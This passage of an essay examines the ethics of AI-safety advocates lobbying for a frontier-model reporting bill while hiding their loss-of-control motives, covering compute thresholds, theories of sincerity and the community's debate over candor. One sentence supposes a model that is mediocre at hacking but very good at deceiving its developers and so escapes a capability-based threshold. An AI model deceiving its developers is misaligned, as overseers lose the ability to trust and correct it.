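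The EU act has the widest set of purposes. Its explanation of systemic risk mentions chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, failures of human control, discrimination and threats to democracy. This gives every faction something to cite, but officials still have to decide which risks to prioritize, much like the judge who has to interpret a law whose supporters never agreed on its purpose.

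Congress could replace the state rules. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported in June on a bipartisan draft bill that would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws. If Congress added a new reporting duty to such a bill, it would have to choose among these designs, and it would probably choose based on the reason that had persuaded the most members.

### A threshold that stops suiting everyone

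People can agree on the number in a reporting law and still disagree about why reports are needed. Suppose three members of a committee have to agree on a threshold for the advocate's bill. One shares the advocate's fear of loss of control and wants reports on any model above a certain level of ability. She would accept a threshold between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The senator wants the security agencies to concentrate on the few leading models that a hostile state would most like to steal, so he would accept 10^26 to 10^27. The third member cares about present harms. She wants to cover companies with many customers without burdening small ones, and would accept 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26. The only number all three accept is 10^26, and they write it into the bill.

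Developers keep finding ways to train models with less computation. If training efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26/3^*t* operations after *t* years. That number falls to 10^25 when *t* = ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1 years. A developer could then build an equally capable model without having to report it.

Tripling is a reasonable assumption. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of 2.8 in a year and tenfold in 2.2 years. Their uncertainty range for the halving time was five to fourteen months, so a tenfold reduction could take anywhere from 1.4 to 3.9 years. The estimate is also an average over many models and techniques, so the computation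 needed for a particular ability could fall much faster or slower.

Suppose also that the largest training runs grow fourfold each year. After 2.1 years they will be about 18 times as large as today. Each member's preferred range then depends on what the threshold was supposed to measure.

| Member's concern | What the threshold is meant to capture | Range accepted now | Range accepted after 2.1 years |
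|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A fixed level of ability | 10^25 to 10^26 | 10^24 to 10^25 |
| Theft by hostile states | The leading models | 10^26 to 10^27 | About 2 × 10^27 to 2 × 10^28 |
| Present harms | Companies with many customers | 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 |

The three ranges no longer overlap, although no one's priorities have changed. The member who fears loss of control wants the threshold lowered, because models she considers dangerous now fall below it. The senator would rather raise it. Hostile states can probably train models of that ability themselves by now, so they have less reason to steal one, and a lower threshold would flood the agencies with reports about models that no longer interest them. The third member is still content with 10^26, and because she holds the deciding vote, the threshold stays there.

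Either of the others could have reason to reconsider. The member who fears loss of control might decide that a model of a certain ability was less dangerous than they had thought if it had been in wide use for two years without trouble. The senator might discover that criminals who could never afford to train a model were stealing older ones. But they would be responding to different evidence, and there is no reason to expect them to settle on the same number again.

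Lawmakers can plan for this by deciding in advance who may change the threshold and on what grounds. The EU act lets the Commission adjust it to keep up with better algorithms and more efficient hardware. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model, though the legislature would have to make the change. Both arrangements allow for the threshold becoming outdated, but officials still need to know whether they are trying to track a level of ability or the size of the largest models.

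The June 2026 order avoids the problem by testing what a model can do instead of counting the operations used to train it. A model that can break into a bank's computers is just as able to do so if it was trained with less computation. But officials have to choose which ability to test, and in this order they chose hacking. A model that was mediocre at hacking and very good at deceiving its developers could stay below the order's threshold however much computation was used to train it.

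The advocate could try to keep the rule consistent with her own reason by adding a clause that cuts the computing threshold by two-thirds each year. The senator would then ask why a measure against theft should cover more and more models that foreign governments could easily build themselves, and she could not answer him by appealing to theft.

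## Where shared support ends and misrepresentation begins

The advocate could avoid that question by writing the falling threshold into the bill without telling the senator. His staff may have asked her to help with the technical drafting, and the clause would be only two lines long. He would then be sponsoring a bill against theft that, within a few years, would cover many models no foreign government needed to steal.

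Few people would defend this, but it differs greatly from what she did at their first meeting, when she talked about theft and left out loss of control. To find where she starts to misrepresent her reasons, we can keep the senator and the bill the same and vary what she does. Rawls's rules do not bind her in a private meeting about ordinary legislation, so the table's Rawls column shows what she could do if she chose to follow them.

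| What the advocate does | Does Sunstein's idea cover it? | Would Rawls allow it? | Would convergence theorists allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes both reasons and mentions only theft | It covers the agreement but not her silence | Yes | Yes, if theft gives the senator a sufficient reason |
| Thinks theft is a real but slight reason | It covers the agreement but not her silence | Only if she thinks theft would justify the bill | Yes, if theft gives the senator a sufficient reason |
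| Thinks the theft argument is unsound and says "on your view" | Only in part, because they agree on the result alone | Yes, if she explains what she is doing | Yes, if he has good grounds for his view |
| Thinks the theft argument is unsound and asserts it | No, because they only seem to share a reason | No | No, though he might still have a sufficient reason for the law |
| Denies her fear of losing control when he asks | No | No | No |
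| Adds a clause that only loss of control explains | No, because he has not knowingly agreed to the clause | Only with a sufficient public reason for the clause | Only if he has a sufficient reason for the clause |

### Offering a reason she believes

An advocate who thinks that theft and loss of control would each justify the bill is in the strongest position. She and the senator agree on a result and a modest reason for it, and she believes that the reason is sufficient and would still persuade him if he thought about it harder. What she says is honest, but Sunstein's idea cannot settle whether she may leave out her other reason, because the senator does not know she has one.

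If she gives theft little weight, it matters what she is comparing it with. Suppose the reporting duty would cost companies $10 million a year, and she thinks it would prevent $15 million a year in expected losses from theft. She may still regard that as trivial beside a catastrophe. Preventing theft would then justify the bill by itself, and Rawls would let her say so even if it barely motivates her.

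But she may think the bill would prevent only $2 million in theft losses. If theft were the only consideration, she would oppose it. She can still call theft one reason for the bill, but she cannot present it as enough on its own. The senator might estimate $50 million, which on the convergence view could give him a sufficient reason to support the bill, even though she lacks one based on theft alone. But he may have formed his estimate by listening to her. She could avoid misleading him by saying, "Theft is only part of the case for this bill, but it's the part your committee deals with."

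### Offering a reason she does not believe

Suppose instead that she has concluded a register would not stop any spies. She can tell the senator that the bill makes sense on his view as long as she adds that she does not share that view, a form of argument Rawls would call conjecture.

Brian Carey's rule lets a speaker offer an argument she rejects if she says what she thinks of it. Jonathan Quong would object, because he thinks people owe each other sincerity, which means offering others only arguments that they could justifiably accept (Tyndal 2019, *Public Reason, Non-Public Reasons, and the Accessibility Requirement*). Carey's rule would replace this duty with a weaker one, as the title of his article, *Public Reason-Honesty, Not Sincerity*, suggests.

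Baldwin Wong sets out Carey's case in *Accessibility, Pluralism, and Honesty*. Carey points out that careful people disagree about hard questions, so an argument the speaker considers flawed may turn out to be good, and offering it openly gives her and her listener a chance to find out. Carey also thinks honesty makes manipulation much less effective, because a listener who knows the speaker's opinion of the argument can be on his guard. Carey compares the speaker to a utilitarian philosophy professor who teaches the rival theories so well that some students adopt them. The professor has led those students to believe something she considers false, but she has not wronged them.

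Wong replies that the comparison is misleading, because a professor should not aim for any particular conclusion. An official who encourages colleagues to believe something false so they will vote her way is using them, even if she admits it. Wong adds that ordinary people often cannot tell whether an expert who claims to argue from their point of view is serving their interests.

Who is right may depend on what the two people disagree about. If the senator thinks defense is the government's first duty, the advocate has no special knowledge that would show he is mistaken, and she can reason from his belief without taking advantage of him. But whether a register would stop spies is a question of fact, and she may have evidence he lacks. Tyndal describes a similar case, in which Ari tries to win Sky's support for a policy by arguing from Sky's existing beliefs, knowing those beliefs are poorly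 formed and the argument depends on invalid inferences. Tyndal is generally permissive about the reasons citizens may offer, but accepts that this is manipulation.

If the advocate has read three studies showing that registers do not help to catch spies, the words "on your view" are accurate but not enough, because she expects that the senator would change his view if he read the studies too. Gaus's version of convergence would not excuse her either, since Gaus argued from his colleague's theory only because he thought the colleague had good grounds for it. So the advocate has to tell the senator that she doubts the argument and why.

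If she drops the qualification and asserts that the register will stop spies, she is misrepresenting her beliefs, even if the register does turn out to stop them. In that case the senator had a sufficient reason for the law all along, and convergence theorists could say that the law was justified to him, but she still told him something she thought was false.

*Motive Matters* (Neblo 2014) describes some Democrats in Congress who opposed stricter fuel efficiency standards because of pressure from industry and unions, but argued that the standards would make driving less safe. Heavy vehicles do protect their occupants better in a crash, but they also take longer to stop, so they crash more often, and they are more likely to kill people in other cars. Neblo thinks these Democrats knew their argument was bogus. It was useful to them because it was partly true, and an advocate could find the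 theft argument useful for the same reason.

### Denials and hidden clauses

If a senator asks an advocate whether a bill is really about runaway AI, and she says no even though that is why she supports it, she is lying. Carey's rule, read literally, does not cover this, because it only requires her to say what she thinks of the reasons she offers. But in defending the rule, Carey assumes that speakers do not lie about their intentions or beliefs.

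She can avoid lying without explaining everything she fears. She could say, "My group does work on that, but I'd like to keep to theft today." The senator could then press her or drop the subject. Saying "This bill is about protecting American models" would be literally true, but it is no better than a denial if she expects him to take it as a no.

In the other versions of the meeting, she and the senator agree about what the bill should do. In the version with the hidden clause, he thinks the threshold is fixed and she knows it will fall, so they have no agreement about the clause, not even an incompletely theorized one. Being scrupulously honest about theft would not help, because theft does not explain the clause.

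She could tell the senator, "This clause is there because of my worry, not yours. If you can live with it, we'll support your exemption for universities." He might accept the clause to get the exemption. Politicians often make compromises like this, and they do not need to agree on a reason as long as each knows what the other is getting.

### Whether motives matter

One could object that all this pays too much attention to the advocate. If the theft argument is good, the senator has a good reason to support the bill, whatever the advocate's motives for coming to see him. Neblo says most contemporary liberal theorists similarly think that hypocrites do little harm if they have to justify their policies in public. The political theorist Judith Shklar even called hypocrisy "one of the few vices to bolster liberal democracy."

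Neblo thinks public justification is a weak safeguard, because there are usually more reasons than policies. Almost any proposal that reaches Congress has a respectable argument in its favor, so people who want it for bad reasons can cite a good one. In 1901, Alabama's constitutional convention took the vote away from people convicted of certain crimes, and records of its debates show that the aim was white supremacy. The Supreme Court struck the provision down in 1985. According to Neblo, the legislature then debated similar measures using only acceptable reasons, and even more people permanently lost the vote. He grants that racial animosity might have played no significant part the second time, but he doubts it.

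Neblo proposes a stricter test of sincerity. People should set aside any reasons they could not properly offer in public and ask whether they would still support the policy. Everyone in a winning coalition should have acceptable reasons that she sincerely finds decisive, though these can differ from person to person. In a footnote, Neblo says he has concerns about incompletely theorized agreements, but accepts that democratic politics sometimes needs them. He also thinks people show a kind of respect when they mention only their acceptable reasons, provided those reasons would be enough for them to support the policy, but not when a majority imposes its will "via polite lies."

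The advocate passes this test. Neblo is worried about motives like racial dislike, but the advocate's decisive reason is a fear of losing control of AI, which is an acceptable reason for the bill. She would pass even if she asserted the theft argument while thinking it worthless. Neblo designed the test to catch hidden bad motives, so it can miss someone who hides a good motive behind a bad argument.

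Neblo's defense of leaving reasons out helps the advocate less than it seems to, because the senator could look into her fear himself, whereas he could not look into a religious revelation. Neblo's discussion of personal criticism is more relevant to her. He argues that pointing out a speaker's motives does not refute what she says, but can be a fair objection to her saying it. If the senator discovers that the advocate never believed the theft argument, he learns nothing about theft, but he does learn that she will tell him things she does not believe. This matters because he relies on her for much that he cannot check.

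### Five questions for the advocate

Before the meeting, the advocate could ask herself five questions:

1. Do I believe the reason I am offering?
2. Would it support this version of the policy by itself?
3. Would I answer truthfully if he asked about my other reasons?
4. Does he know that our reasons differ?
5. Would he withdraw his support if he learned mine?

The advocate may find it hard to know what she believes, because people talk themselves into arguments that suit them. Neblo imagines a farmer who opposes many federal programs on the grounds that the government should not micromanage the economy. The farmer produces ethanol, however, and he supports a subsidy for it on the grounds that the environment is too important to leave to the market. He may sincerely believe both arguments, but we would want to know whether he applies the second to programs that do not pay him. The advocate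 could ask herself whether she supports measures against theft that would do nothing about loss of control, such as stricter background checks at AI companies. If she has never taken an interest in them, she may believe in the theft problem less than she thinks.

She also has to ask whether preventing theft supports each important provision of the policy, since it may justify a register but not a falling threshold. One reason doesn't always have to be enough by itself. Suppose she values the bill's effect on theft at $6 million a year and its effect on loss of control at another $6 million, and the bill costs $10 million. Neither reason justifies the bill alone, but together they do. She can honestly offer theft as part of the case if she says there is another part.

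An advocate who stays silent but is ready to answer questions truthfully is not lying, and many people would ask nothing more of a lobbyist. Fallon (2017), in *A Theory of Judicial Candor*, describes a similar minimum for judges, who must not say things they believe to be false or misleading, on a narrow conception of candor. The advocate could meet that standard by avoiding misleading statements and answering every question honestly.

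But the senator has to know what to ask. Alfour (2026) says in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that most policymakers have not heard of the risk of extinction from superintelligence. If the senator hasn't either, he will not ask whether the bill is about runaway AI, and her willingness to say yes will be of little use to him.

If he knows that their reasons differ, he can ask about hers or decide he does not care. That would make her silence about loss of control much easier to defend. It would not excuse her for making an argument she thinks is unsound, because he could know about her fears and still believe her when she says the register will stop spies.

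### If the senator would withdraw

Suppose the advocate is fairly sure that the senator would drop the bill if he knew what she feared. Kant proposed a test for political principles, which is roughly whether people could still act on them if everyone knew about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says one can read this test as purely negative, so a principle may pass and still be wrong. The advocate would seem to fail the test if her plan works only if the senator does not understand it.

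Carey's definition of manipulation includes withholding information because one believes it would lead the other person to the "wrong" conclusion. By this definition, an advocate who leaves out loss of control because mentioning it would lose her the senator's vote is manipulating him, even if she believes everything she says about theft. Leaving it out because the meeting is short would not count as manipulation.

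The definition seems too broad, however, because the senator might withdraw out of mere dislike. Suppose he supports a bill on school meals but would abandon it if he learned that the woman who proposed it was an atheist. She may well keep quiet about her beliefs because she expects him to react badly. But her atheism has no bearing on the merits of the bill, and if she had to disclose it, children could lose the meals because of his prejudice. Some senators may have a similar dislike of people they regard as doomers.

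So it matters why he would withdraw his support. The advocate should ask whether he would learn anything from her own reason about the policy's likely effects, or about what she and her allies will demand next.

If a stranger who cared only about theft had brought the senator exactly the same bill and then left town, courts and agencies would presumably apply it in the same way. If the senator would still prefer the stranger's bill, he may just dislike the advocate's opinions. But the advocate will stay to advise his staff on amendments, comment on the agency's rules, and bring him other proposals, and her fear of losing control will affect what she says each time.

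Suppose she eventually wants the government to limit the size of training runs. To enforce a limit, officials would need to know who was carrying out the largest runs, and they could find that in the register. A senator who opposed any limit might still want the register, but he would have good reason to add a sentence restricting how officials could use it. If she hid her aim, she would deprive him of the chance to amend the bill, which he might have preferred to withdrawing his support.

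She could reply that he will be free to vote against a limit when someone proposes one, and that most laws make some later law easier to pass. This answer is reasonable if the limit is only a distant hope or the government could easily get the same information elsewhere, but poor if her group has already drafted the limit and is waiting for the register to pass.

### The dispute over candor among AI advocates

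People who fear a catastrophe from AI have argued about this among themselves for several years. In the 2023 essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Gabriel Alfour attacked a line of reasoning they thought was common in AI safety. On this reasoning, people who express extreme beliefs lose credibility on more feasible proposals, so it is better to be tactical while avoiding outright lies. They answered that hiding one's beliefs is lying if it predictably leaves others believing something false, regardless of intent.

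Leahy and Gabe mainly criticized support for responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had called its version a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Gabe thought many supporters privately believed that AI development should already have stopped, and that there was more than a 10 percent chance of everyone dying if it continued. They challenged these supporters to say so.

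One critic replied in the comments that many of the people accused of dishonesty thought policies other than a pause could bring the risk below 10 percent. If so, they were not hiding their real view when they called for such policies. The charge of dishonesty depends on what people actually think, and calling for a moderate policy is not evidence that someone secretly believes in a radical one.

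Alfour defended the broad definition in a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*. Under this definition, a lie is anything, including an omission, that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. He allows exceptions, such as lying to a murderer about where a friend is hiding, or to the public about one's private life. But he warns that people who say different things to different listeners are lying to them, even if they feel they are only emphasizing different parts of their beliefs.

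Alfour's definition of lying is too broad. He accepts that it includes accidental lies, which most of us would call mistakes. His warning would also count against an advocate who talks to one senator about theft and another about present harms, even if she believes both arguments and has published them on the same page. Still, he is right that a speaker can mislead people about her beliefs without saying anything false. He recommends pushing for public conversations and asking very concrete questions, which would make it harder for an advocate to give each senator a different impression.

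In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) asks people not only to be honest but also to name what they think is the real problem. One of his examples of cowardice is a person who thinks superintelligence is a pressing danger but says only that nobody wants AI to help terrorists build biological weapons. She believes what she says, as would anyone, but Soares objects that her listeners will not learn what worries her most.

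Much of the argument that followed was about SB 1047, a California bill that Soares says more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Soares had urged the drafters to be explicit about extinction. One drafter concluded from the veto that a slightly weaker bill might have become law. Soares concluded that politicians had seen the bill as an attempt to regulate an ordinary industry, and that a call for annual reports seems "fishy" from people who think everyone may die. He admits the evidence fits both interpretations.

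Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that a stronger bill than SB 1047 would have been easier to attack, and he could not see who would have switched to supporting it. He thought SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, though it was far from everything he wanted. He also thought it was obviously false that people in politics should always describe an issue as they see it, regardless of their audience.

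Most of this disagreement is about tactics. Soares reports that five of the seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached about their book praised it strongly, which suggests that blunt talk does less harm than many advocates fear. But the sample is small, and most elected officials declined to comment. Concealment would still be dishonest even if Shlegeris is right that candor loses votes.

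Soares comes closer to an argument about honesty when he says SB 1047 implied that annual reports could deal with the problem fairly well. But a bill probably doesn't imply this. Legislators often pass partial measures, and a law requiring seat belts doesn't imply that cars don't need brakes. The drafters would have misled people if they had said the reports were enough while believing otherwise.

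The starkest statement is not always the most honest one. Another commenter, who puts the risk at around 25 percent, said he could not honestly announce that AI development "is ridiculous and should stop" without saying what kind of stop he wanted, because some kinds could make things much worse. He compared such an announcement to leftists in Iran calling for an end to the Shah's regime without knowing what would replace it.

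Others defend coalitions built around more familiar worries. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) quotes John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network. He says that extinction is his main concern, but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination," including parents' fears for their children and opposition to data centers. He says this openly to a reporter, but a parent who joins a campaign about chatbots may not read the interview. If the campaign will later ask her to support a halt to AI development, she has a reason to want to know that when she joins.

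Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, thinks harms to jobs and children have a common cause, which is a small group of billionaires with no guardrails who are trying to concentrate power. He sees fear of extinction as another way of looking at the same problem. If he is right, an advocate who worries about extinction but talks about jobs is offering something close to her own reason. But a publicly owned laboratory, fully accountable to voters, might still build a system that nobody could control, and someone who joined to fight billionaires might not object to that laboratory.

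Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, blames a backlash against concern about AI risk partly on people who used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He wants a sober discussion based on facts. His warning is about how to talk about the danger, whereas Soares says that by courage he means the content of what people say, not their tone. Soares suggests telling a senator what one believes, adding that the senator doesn't have to agree, and then saying, "we can work together in areas where our interests overlap." An advocate who said this and then made a sincere case about theft would have little to hide, and the senator could still vote for the bill.

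Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, is skeptical of broad coalitions for a different reason. He told Transformer that a movement that took up everyone's concerns might drop its concern about extinction. In *The Devil You Know*, he urges safety advocates to make an open deal with the "tech right", the pro-technology group around President Trump, with each side knowing that the other wants something different. They would bargain over safety rules for the most advanced models and a federal law that overrides state ones. He thinks this is safer than relying on populists who currently support safety measures, because their commitments are "incidental" and could change once they are in power. The advocate therefore has as much reason to ask about the senator's motives as he has to ask about hers. If he supports the reporting bill only because theft is in the news, she should find out before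 she spends a year helping him pass it.
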